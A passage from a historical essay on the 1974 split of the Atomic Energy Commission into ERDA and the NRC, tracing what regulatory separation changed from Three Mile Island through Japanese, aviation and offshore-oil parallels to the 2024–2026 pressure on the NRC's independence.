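| Atomic Energy Commission | $3,779 million | 5,988 |
| Department of the Interior | $372 million | 1,106 |
| National Science Foundation | $37 million | 13 |
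| Total | $4,188 million | 7,107 |

The new agency was responsible for all forms of energy, but 90 percent of its money and 84 percent of its permanent staff came from the AEC, which had handled only nuclear energy. Another 85,000 or so contractor employees also came from the AEC. Senators had worried about this imbalance, and their bill barred any "unwarranted priority" for a single technology. In the final law, Congress called more loosely for developing all energy sources "consistent with warranted priorities."

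ERDA lasted less than three years. On October 1, 1977, it became part of the new Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

### Facilities that still regulated themselves

The split applied mainly to the commercial industry. ERDA inherited the AEC's weapons plants, plutonium production reactors, uranium enrichment plants and national laboratories. As before, contractors ran them, and the agency was responsible for both their output and their safety. Military programs made up $1,542 million of the AEC budget that went to ERDA, slightly more than civilian energy programs.

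Congress gave the NRC authority over a few government facilities. ERDA would need a license for a demonstration breeder reactor that produced power for a utility or tested the design for commercial use. The same rule applied to other demonstration reactors, except those that already existed. The NRC would also license storage facilities for high-level waste from commercial plants and new long-term storage facilities for ERDA's own high-level waste. The Senate committee wanted regulators to learn about new reactors early, before companies applied to build them.

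ERDA had an assistant administrator for environment and safety, but that official reported to the administrator responsible for producing plutonium and weapons. ERDA therefore kept the AEC's combined mandate at Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina, where the AEC had made bomb materials. There were arguments for this arrangement, since much of the work was secret and the NRC had little experience with weapons plants. But secrecy also made outsiders less likely to notice if production took priority over safety. These sites were a large part of what the government inherited. The Department of Energy (2025) quoted its historian, Eric Boyle, as saying that in recent years more than two-thirds of the department's budget had gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, including research, managing the stockpile and cleaning up contamination.

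### The end of the Joint Committee

The 1974 act left in place the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which now oversaw two agencies with different duties. In August 1974 Melvin Price of Illinois was its chairman, John Pastore of Rhode Island was vice chairman, and Holifield was still a member (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). Holifield and Craig Hosmer, two of the committee's strongest supporters of nuclear power, left Congress a few months later, and Pastore left at the end of 1976.

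The House took away the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power over legislation in January 1977, and the Senate did the same in February. Congress formally abolished the committee that September. Both chambers divided its work among several committees, so different committees now oversaw nuclear regulation and nuclear weapons. In the House, regulation went to the Interior Committee under Morris Udall, who was already questioning the NRC about its use of Rasmussen's study.

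## What separation changed, in the United States and elsewhere, 1975–2023

The NRC opened in January 1975 with no duty to promote nuclear power, but most of its staff came from the AEC, which had that duty. Two months later, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a cable seal while checking for air leaks with a lit candle. According to the NRC's timeline of its first fifty years, the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The agency wrote new fire rules but did much less about small leaks and operators' mistakes, although Rasmussen's study had identified them as major sources of risk.

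### The warnings before Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps began injecting water. The operators stopped them because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, and they took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. The reactor was running at low power, and its core survived.

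In 1978 an NRC inspector tried for about five months to get his office to take the operators' mistake seriously. He then used the agency's "open-door policy" to see two of the commissioners, who thought the matter deserved a closer look. A week later, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators there cut back the emergency water for the same reason, and for more than two hours they did not realize they had a loss-of-coolant accident. About half the core melted, though the NRC's *Our History* notes that there was no major release of dangerous radiation.

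President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that people at several levels of the NRC had raised the problem of the misleading water level, but that the matter "fell between the cracks." When the NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse incident, it used the heading "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the emergency water.

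In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further study of various accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant's Unit 2 began commercial operation. The NRC's staff classified this as a "generic" issue, meaning one that affected many plants, and the agency's practice was not to hold up individual licenses over generic issues. The NRC licensed Unit 2 in 1978 with the issue unresolved.

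The NRC also did not examine the relief valve closely. It focused on equipment labeled "safety-related," and the utility initially decided which equipment got that label. The relief valve did not get it because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve did not get it because the relief valve was in front of it.

Separating promotion from regulation could not have fixed all of these failures. Many agencies with a single duty have offices that do not share information, or inspectors who rely on paperwork. The plant's main NRC inspector relied on it for an inspection he completed shortly before the accident, and did not physically examine any equipment. Other failures look more like the AEC's. In 1975 the NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but it delayed after the Atomic Industrial Forum objected, partly because the instruments would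 cover the "Class 9" accidents that the AEC had considered too unlikely to analyze. During the accident, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the operators' confusion.

The Kemeny Commission thought that the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC. It quoted a sitting NRC commissioner who believed the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry." The Kemeny Commission itself wrote that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had "not given primary consideration to overall safety issues." It also shared Justice Douglas's 1961 fear that money already invested in a plant could sway the safety review. By the time of the full review, a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make regulators reluctant to order major changes.

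But the commission also described a "mindset" that is harder to blame on promotion. Regulators and manufacturers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe at great length, and had come to assume that a plant able to survive one could survive anything smaller. Only automatic equipment can respond fast enough to a large break, so they paid little attention to the operators, who have hours to help or make things worse during a small leak. The AEC's opponents had encouraged this focus on large breaks, since the emergency cooling hearings were mostly about them too.

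The commission concluded that the NRC could not provide an acceptable level of safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes. It wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners. Carter kept all five but gave the chairman more power, and he appointed a new chairman to replace Joseph Hendrie. The NRC then put much more emphasis on operator training, small equipment failures, emergency planning and the records of operating plants. It made these changes only after the accident, which came four years after Congress had freed it from promoting nuclear power. According to Wellock and Boyle, both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

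### The charge of overcaution

Other critics think that when Congress removed the duty to promote nuclear power, it also weakened the regulator's reason to compare the risks of reactors with those of coal. The public will blame the NRC for an accident at a reactor it licensed, but hardly anyone will blame it for the deaths from air pollution when a utility gives up on a reactor and burns coal instead. The NRC therefore has good reason to ask for one more study.

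The argument usually comes with a complaint about how the country reacted to Three Mile Island. In *TMI Lessons*, a post on a blog critical of the NRC, Devanney objects to inquiries that assumed such accidents are intolerable, when this one did no detectable radiation harm to the public. It is fair to ask whether the harm a safety rule addresses justifies the rule, but the AEC's record is weak support for letting one agency make that comparison. The AEC believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, yet in its 1965 truce with the coal industry it agreed to keep quiet about coal's air pollution.

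The critics' most striking evidence is that no reactor whose owner applied to build it after the NRC opened in 1975 entered commercial operation until July 31, 2023, when Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia did. Construction times also grew, from typically five or six years for reactors that started up in the early 1970s to more than ten for many of those finished in the late 1980s. This was partly because new requirements after Three Mile Island made utilities redo work on half-built plants.

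Much of what changed after the AEC was split had other causes. American utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for three decades. The cancellations began well before the Three Mile Island accident, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than the AEC and the utilities had forecast and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. Licensing delays also began well before the split.

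The NRC took just under four years to license the new reactors at Vogtle, about a quarter of the fifteen years between application and operation. Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, applied on March 28, 2008, and received the license in February 2012. Unit 3 entered service more than eleven years later, and Unit 4 followed in April 2024. Most of the time after licensing went on construction, which suffered from an unfinished design, badly made parts and the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactor's designer. The project's cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The time spent on the license review probably understates the influence of regulation, since the builders also had to get the NRC's approval for many changes to the licensed design during construction.

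The critics have a stronger case on unfamiliar designs. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval at the end of 2016 after spending more than $500 million on its application. The NRC approved the design in 2020 and certified it in early 2023. Requiring that much money and time before construction favors large companies. But in November 2023 NuScale and a group of utilities canceled what would have been the first plant, because its expected cost had risen and too few utilities had signed up to buy the power.

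The NRC had tried to make licensing more predictable. In 1989 it created the combined license that Vogtle later used. This license replaced separate permits for construction and operation, and moved most of the safety review to before construction. In the late 1990s the NRC began a program to base its rules more on calculated risk, partly to avoid stifling innovation and overburdening the industry.

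There is also good evidence that the NRC weighed costs even though it had no duty to promote nuclear power. Hendrie told Congress that the agency had not imposed stricter emergency planning on running plants because it had to balance costs against safety, although the Kemeny Commission found no significant cost burden. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC sometimes reduced fines to spare utilities financial hardship.

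In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks around the nozzles in the vessel's lid. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until February 16, 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to limit the owner's financial losses.

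In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight, which campaigns against government misconduct, had already accused the agency of being too lenient. The group documented decades of delay in resolving known safety problems and wrote that many observers believed the industry had captured its regulator.

Both sides could be partly right, since an agency could easily be too lenient with existing plants and too demanding of new reactor designs. Owners of existing plants are powerful advocates for leniency because they lose money every day a plant is shut, and they will argue with the NRC about it. A new type of reactor may have only a small company behind it and has no operating record for the regulator to rely on. The Kemeny Commission warned that the rules had become so voluminous and complex that they could "serve as a negative factor in nuclear safety," because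 everyone worked so hard on complying that they confused compliance with safety.

### Japan and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Until 2012, Japan kept its main nuclear regulator inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), founded in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office could only advise. In *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation on regulators with competing duties, Carrigan (2012) notes that criticism of NISA closely resembled criticism of the AEC some 35 years earlier.

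The criticism had some basis. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, told the government that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, was concealing a crack. Officials gave the company his name and told it to inspect its own reactors. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site might reach 15.7 meters, more than twice the height the plant could withstand. The company did not give NISA that figure until March 7, 2011. Four days later an earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant's defenses, and three cores melted. In 2012 an inquiry by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the company.

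By August 2011 the Japanese government planned to merge NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission into a new agency in the Environment Ministry. The Diet instead created a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its own commissioners make its decisions. Like the NRC, it took most of its first employees from the old regulator. The Diet added a "no-return" rule to stop them from going back to the ministries that promoted nuclear power, a possibility Congress had not addressed when it created the NRC in 1974.

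In 2013, the new regulator issued much tougher rules on earthquakes and tsunamis than the old one had, and it applied them to existing plants. By the end of 2023, only 12 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident were back in service. But courts and local governments also kept reactors closed, and owners retired many of them. A disaster on that scale would also have made almost any regulator stricter, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from moving the regulator out of the ministry.

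Throughout NISA's existence, Japan had also been bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on civilian nuclear power plants that came into force in 1996 with Japan as a party. Article 8, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), requires each country to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator's work and that of any organization involved in "the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy." The word "utilization" means that the rule also covers government bodies that run plants.

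The article separates functions but does not require the regulator to be outside the ministry responsible for energy, and it does not define "effective". A government could therefore claim to comply by giving its regulator a distinct job and name within a ministry that wanted more reactors. The treaty has no penalties, and governments enforce it mainly by reviewing one another's reports. It had 95 parties by April 2024, according to the IAEA (2024), the United Nations' nuclear agency, so the principle behind the American split of 1974 is now close to a world standard, at least on paper.

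The same article requires a country to give its regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources." A regulator without these can be ineffective even if it is fully separate. The AEC's regulators had lacked money and control over research as well as independence.

### Aviation after 1996

From its creation in 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote air travel and keep it safe. In May 1996 a plane flown by the discount airline ValuJet crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said that the FAA had been too protective of a fast-growing airline. Congress removed the promotional duty that October but changed little else about the agency.

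Congress tried to resolve the FAA's conflict in 1996 by making safety the highest priority and changing a few words elsewhere in the law, but it left more of the old mandate than the usual account suggests. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a law review article on agencies with several goals, quotes the version in force in 2000, under which the FAA's head was still to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" along with the safety of air commerce. The article lists the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals.

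Congress also left in place a system under which manufacturers' employees did much of the FAA's certification work. The FAA had delegated this work for decades because it could not afford enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, and the manufacturers' engineers knew the designs best. At Boeing, a special unit of the company's own employees approved parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf.

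Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off, and it could act repeatedly. Boeing made the software more powerful late in the design, and the FAA officials responsible for key decisions did not fully understand the change. MCAS caused a Lion Air plane to crash in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines plane to crash in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

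Congress had removed most of the promotional language more than twenty years earlier, so the formal mandate can hardly explain these failures. The FAA depended on the company for its knowledge of the aircraft, much as Price's regulators had depended on the Division of Reactor Development for their experiments. In 2020 Congress limited what the FAA could delegate on critical parts of a design and gave it more control over the employees who acted for it. Large American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and the end of 2023, but better aircraft, training and reporting of minor incidents probably did more for that record than the earlier change in the FAA's mandate.

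### The offshore oil agency

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by the oil company BP, killed eleven workers and started an oil spill of several million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated and inspected offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. President Obama complained of "a scandalously close relationship" between the companies and the agency. About a month after the explosion, the department announced that it would divide the MMS into three. It separated the revenue office in October 2010 and split leasing and safety between two new bureaus a year later.

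Carrigan found that combining conflicting duties only partly explained the failures of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), despite the agency's resemblance to the AEC. The Interior Department had created the MMS in 1982 because dividing the duties between two agencies had worked badly. The Geological Survey had neglected revenue collection and failed to coordinate its offshore work with the Bureau of Land Management. In 2010 and 2011 the department again separated the duties it had merged to solve those problems.

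Carrigan compared the two halves of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) through records of their staff, budgets and appearances before Congress. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff mainly in Louisiana, a thousand miles away, with little contact between them. He concluded that because of this separation, collecting money from oil companies did little to weaken safety inspection.

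The same part of the agency did handle both leasing and safety, and Carrigan thought this made it possible for development to come before safety. But he attributed the agency's priorities mainly to politicians and voters who wanted more domestic oil. If he is right, the same pressure could act on a separate safety bureau. His explanation also fits the AEC, whose regulators and commissioners had agreed to cut radiation limits more than tenfold before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy stopped them in 1970. The committee's abolition in 1977 may have contributed as much to the NRC's independence as anything in the 1974 act.

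### Testing the idea on 144 agencies

Disasters are a biased sample of agencies with two duties, because no one writes reports on the agencies that perform both adequately. Carrigan therefore looked for the same pattern across the federal government. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office graded nearly every federal program. For 1,062 of these programs, Carrigan used only the part of the grade that measured results, mainly whether the program had met its goals. He averaged the scores for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programs with larger budgets. The agencies' scores averaged about 55 out of 100 and ranged from 2.5 to 93.

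He counted an agency as having mixed duties if it had at least one program that regulated and at least one that did something else. These agencies scored worse on average than both agencies that only regulated and agencies that did not regulate at all. The result held after he allowed for each agency's funding, political leanings and department.

Carrigan found that agencies combining regulation with other work did about equally badly at both. This does not fit the usual criticism of the AEC, that promotion crowded out safety. By that reasoning, regulatory programs should have scored worse than other programs in the same agency. Agencies that combined several kinds of non-regulatory work did not usually do worse than others, so something about adding regulation to other work seems to cause trouble for both.

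The common explanation is that employees with conflicting goals do not know which to put first. Carrigan tested this using survey data on how well federal employees understood the connection between their work and their agency's goals. Confusion accounted for some of the poor performance, but mixed agencies still did worse after he allowed for it. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting positions toward the people they dealt with. The AEC did this at Lagoona Beach, where it gave Walker Cisler's company research money while judging whether the company's reactor was safe.

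These studies are much better evidence than a list of disasters, but they measure whether agencies met goals they had helped to choose, which is narrower than safety. A regulator with undemanding safety targets could score well until an accident happened. Congress also did not assign duties at random. It may give mixed duties to agencies whose work is harder to begin with, in which case splitting those agencies would not raise their scores.

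Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always split such agencies. His mathematical model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that one agency can do better than two, even when its goals conflict, if the work behind them needs enough coordination. Congress seems to have accepted a similar argument after the financial crisis. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, argued that supervising banks gave the central bank knowledge it needed to set interest rates and to lend in an emergency. In 2010 Congress let the Federal Reserve keep bank supervision but moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

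### When a split is worth it

Biber argues that agencies with several goals, under pressure from Congress, favor those that are easy to measure and neglect those that are hard to measure, especially if pursuing the latter would interfere with the other goals. He draws on economic models in which a worker with several tasks does the same because the employer rewards measurable results. In his account, this can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and its officials want what Congress wants. His main example is the Forest Service, which for decades favored timber, measurable in board feet, over wildlife, which is very hard to count.

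The theory fits reactors well. A member of Congress could count the plants the AEC had licensed and the megawatts they produced, but nobody could count the accidents its regulators had prevented. The theory also explains why the NRC remained preoccupied with licensing after the split. Even an agency that only regulates has some results that are easy to count, such as licenses issued, and others that are not, such as accidents prevented.

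Biber compares several remedies, of which a split is only one:

| Remedy | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Congress makes the decision itself | Since 1964 only Congress can create or remove a protected wilderness area | It takes a great deal of Congress's time |
| Split the agency | The AEC in 1974, and the immigration service in 2002 | It works badly if the tasks depend on each other |
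| Change how the agency thinks | The environmental statements required since 1970 | Staff may resist |
| Let another agency comment | Agencies that take part in each other's decisions | The first agency can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency block decisions | The Fish and Wildlife Service's review of projects that threaten endangered species | Lawsuits and delay |

He expects a split to help when the goals conflict and one is hard to measure, because a new agency can hire people who care about the neglected goal and judge them by it. A split helps much less when the tasks are intertwined. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would spend their time negotiating, and any agency set up to settle their disputes would face the original conflict again.

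By this test, civilian reactors were a good candidate for a split, because a company or government laboratory can design a reactor and a separate regulator can then review it, without the two needing to make every decision together. The regulator does need the developers' data and experiments, and in 1954 this need was one of the main arguments for a single agency.

But the AEC had wasted much of that advantage. Carrigan points out that separating functions inside an agency can reduce conflict but weaken coordination. The AEC's regulators had their own chain of command from 1961, which weakened coordination without doing much to reduce conflict. They answered to the same five commissioners as the reactor developers, yet could not get Milton Shaw to run the experiments they wanted. Congress addressed this problem directly in 1974 by giving the NRC a research office and access to laboratories.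 It made no comparable provision for the FAA in 1996, and the FAA went on relying on Boeing's engineers.

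## Pressure on the nuclear regulator's independence, 2024–2026

For almost fifty years after Congress split up the AEC, the NRC's only duty was to regulate. By 2023 members of both parties wanted more reactors, and many of them thought the agency was too slow and cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. President Trump went much further in 2025, setting deadlines for licensing, putting the agency's rules under White House review and letting some new reactors start without an NRC license.

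### A new mission statement

The House passed the ADVANCE Act (Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy) in May 2024, and the Senate passed it overwhelmingly in June, Utility Dive reported. President Biden signed it in July. Much of the act deals with hiring, schedules and environmental reviews, but Axios (2024) called a short section on the NRC's mission perhaps its biggest and most controversial change. The section required the NRC to add to its mission statement, within a year, that it would regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

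Supporters of updating the NRC's mission thought the agency looked only at the risks of building a reactor and ignored the downsides of not building one. An earlier bill mentioned "the general welfare," a phrase from the 1954 act. Norman, Ahn and Price (2023) defended that idea in *Why Updating the NRC's Mission Isn't the Implementation Nightmare Some Think*, written for the think tank Third Way. They wrote that many lawmakers believed it would let the NRC do more for clean energy and public health. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* also called on the regulator to consider those benefits.

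Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought Congress was giving up the main achievement of 1974, an independent regulator. He wrote in *"ADVANCE Act" Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety* (2024) that Congress was "about to erase 50 years of independent nuclear safety oversight."

The law's text was milder than that. In the wording reprinted by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), Congress told the NRC to stay consistent with the laws of 1954 and 1974 and to keep providing "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* noted that Congress had said it was not changing the NRC's historic independence. Another NRC paper instead emphasized that the agency should not "lose sight of the strategic importance of nuclear energy."

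The NRC (2025) announced a new mission statement that January. Under the old one, the agency licensed and regulated nuclear materials to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*). Under the new one, it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

Lyman overstated the immediate effect, because a mission statement cannot change the legal test for a license. But it does define the purpose of several thousand employees' work. The new wording resembles the part of the 1954 act that required the AEC to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation on unproven reactors. In both cases Congress kept safety as a requirement and warned the regulator against regulating too much.

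### Executive Order 14300

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. The one on the NRC, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes the agency for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy." Congress had created the NRC so that the regulator would not promote nuclear energy. The order also says that, because of the ADVANCE Act, the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power," though the act had only told the agency not to hinder it unnecessarily. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), says the new rules should focus on "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy."

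The order first sets deadlines for the NRC, which must decide within 18 months whether a company can build and run a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing reactor can keep operating. Its review for the Vogtle license took just under four years. The deadlines can be extended only if the applicant fails to do its part, and a cap on the NRC's hourly fees will enforce them. The agency can still say no, but when hard questions prolong a review, the staff will have to choose between missing the deadline, refusing the license and accepting an answer that does not fully satisfy them.

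The order called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them. The NRC had to assign at least 20 officials to writing the rules and work with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project. The order also required the NRC to reorganize and cut staff, although the offices that license new reactors could grow.

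The president's order reopened the dispute that John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin started in 1969 over the risks of low radiation doses. Radiation rules generally assume, as they did, that harm is proportional to dose, and so aim to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a standard that resembles the AEC's "as low as practicable." The order says the assumption lacks a sound scientific basis and tells the NRC to reconsider both it and ALARA. Scientists can reasonably disagree about the assumption because the effect of very small doses is hard to measure. But in 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon it, and the order stated the president's conclusion before the NRC had reviewed the question again.

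The NRC missed the first deadline for many of its proposals. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Newsroom America, which reprints NRC announcements, lists another broad proposal in September. At a meeting covered by AIP, speakers discussed 28 rules in all and expected the final versions in November. But NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Reuters that September that he expected some final rules around the end of the year and others deep into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

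| Subject | What the order requires | Progress by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New reactors | A final decision within 18 months | The NRC is getting closer to this, according to Nieh |
| Designs the government has tested | A faster route to approval | Final rule announced October 22 |
| Public hearings | A streamlined process | Final rule announced October 30 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The smallest staff and role that the law allows | Rule announced November 12 |
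| Radiation limits | A review of ALARA and the assumption behind it | Change proposed |
| Environmental reviews | Revised rules | Narrower reviews proposed |
| Very small reactors | A process for licensing many at once | Rule proposed in May |

### Hearings and the advisory committee

Opponents of a license can still ask for a hearing. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes three hearing tracks. Most cases should take about a year, and the simplest about six months. Hearings used to start after the NRC's staff had finished its technical review, but they will now start as soon as possible after the agency accepts an objection for hearing. This will save months, but opponents may have to argue their case before reading the staff's conclusions. The AEC's critics had a similar problem in 1956, although today's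 critics can read far more of the application.

The change to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) may matter more. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on important safety issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule.

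The committee confronted the China syndrome in 1966 while reviewing Dresden III and Indian Point II, which were larger versions of designs the AEC had already licensed. Nobody knew in advance that these plants would raise a new question. It is sensible not to make a panel of part-time experts review every copy of a familiar reactor, but the value of the new rule will depend on whether the committee can still decide for itself what is noteworthy.

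### White House review and the dismissal of a commissioner

Since 1981 presidents have required ordinary departments to submit important regulations to the White House budget office for review before issuing them. Independent commissions were exempt until Trump extended the requirement to them in February 2025. The NRC now includes a section on this review in its final rules. The review doesn't cover decisions on individual licenses, but a rule can affect every reactor in the country. The budget office could now block a stricter radiation limit, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did in 1970.

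On June 13, 2025, three weeks after the order on the NRC, Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the commission. Hanson, a Democrat, had chaired it from 2021 until January 2025, and his term ran to 2029. He said the president had dismissed him without cause. A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction."

The 1974 act allows a commissioner to be removed for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The AEC's commissioners had the same protection. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. But in May 2025 the Court let Trump keep dismissed members of two federal labor boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, because it thought the boards probably exercised considerable executive power. NRC commissioners write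 regulations and grant licenses, so the same reasoning could easily apply to them. In September the Court agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, in which the administration asked it to overrule the 1935 decision. It heard arguments in December.

Defenders of the president's power to dismiss commissioners make a serious democratic argument that voters can hold a president, but not a commissioner, responsible for what agencies do. For safety, however, a fixed term is most useful when a commissioner has something unwelcome to say. In 1956 Thomas Murray voted against the Lagoona Beach permit and told a senator about the ACRS's doubts, and the law protected him from dismissal for doing so. Whatever the courts decide about the president's power, NRC commissioners have now seen a president dismiss one of their colleagues.

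### Reactors without an NRC license

The Department of Energy took over ERDA's work in 1977, including its authority over the government's own reactors. It used that authority mainly for a few experimental reactors on government land. Executive Order 14301, which Trump signed on the same day as the order on the NRC, told the department to approve at least three privately developed reactors and aim to have them running by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that the department chose 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program in August 2025. Several of the projects are on private land.

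The program's legal basis is an old exemption in the *Atomic Energy Act*. A reactor does not need an NRC license if a company builds it under contract with the Department of Energy and "for the account of" the department, a phrase the department quotes in its standard for the program. The exemption fits awkwardly because private investors are paying for these reactors and the companies want to sell the designs. The 1974 act also requires an NRC license for a new demonstration reactor meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use, so the department has to treat the pilot reactors as research. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* calls the program's legal footing doubtful. One of the companies, Deep Fission, says it intends its test reactor to become a commercial plant with an NRC license.

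The Department of Energy's process has much in common with the NRC's. A company first agrees with the department on the design requirements and the method of safety analysis. It then submits one safety analysis before construction and a final one before operation. The department also applies a similar formal test, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment. It aims to authorize facilities in less than two years.

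The difference is who applies the test. NPR (2025) reported that the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, whose job is to develop nuclear power, was running the program and that the NRC was only consulting. The office was so short of people that it asked universities for volunteers to help speed up its safety reviews. The AEC's Division of Reactor Development also promoted reactors, but it did not license civilian ones.

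### The unpublished safety orders

In the fall and winter of 2025, the department rewrote its internal orders for the pilot reactors. These orders cover almost everything about a reactor's operation, including safety systems, security and environmental protection. In January 2026, NPR (2026) obtained copies and reported that the department had cut many requirements, softened protections for groundwater, and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. A few days later, NPR reported that the department was also exempting the new reactors from environmental review.

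On January 21 the Department of Energy published a proposal to loosen its worker safety regulations and asked for public comments, according to Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026). The law generally requires both steps for a binding regulation but not for an internal order, and the department had made most of its rule changes through internal orders.

The Energy Department also dropped the ALARA radiation standard, in a memo that Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialed on January 9. E&E News' *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* quotes the memo as giving the change "high" urgency for the companies in the pilot programs, and as saying it would help advance talks with the NRC about radiation rules. According to E&E News' *DOE kills radiation safety standard*, supporters of the change argue that ALARA costs a lot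 and makes nobody safer, while others fear that dropping it will weaken a safety-first culture. Either side could be right, but the companies' timetable was a stated reason for changing a standard that protects workers. The 1974 split was supposed to keep that kind of pressure away from safety decisions.

In late February, NPR reported that the department had published the rewritten orders after a Freedom of Information request. In 1965 the AEC showed its unpublished accident study to an industry committee and kept it from everyone else for eight years. The department's orders stayed secret for only about a month after the first news report, largely because reporters could file a Freedom of Information request, an option David Pesonen didn't have. Even so, the companies had months to plan around the rules before anyone living near their reactors could read them.

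### Five reactors start

The program met its goal. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, at Idaho National Laboratory in early June 2026, and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed later that month. Deployable Energy's Unity became the third on June 30 or July 1. Aalo Atomics started the fourth reactor early on July 4, eight months after breaking ground. By August 6, Oklo had started a fifth, the Groves reactor in Texas.

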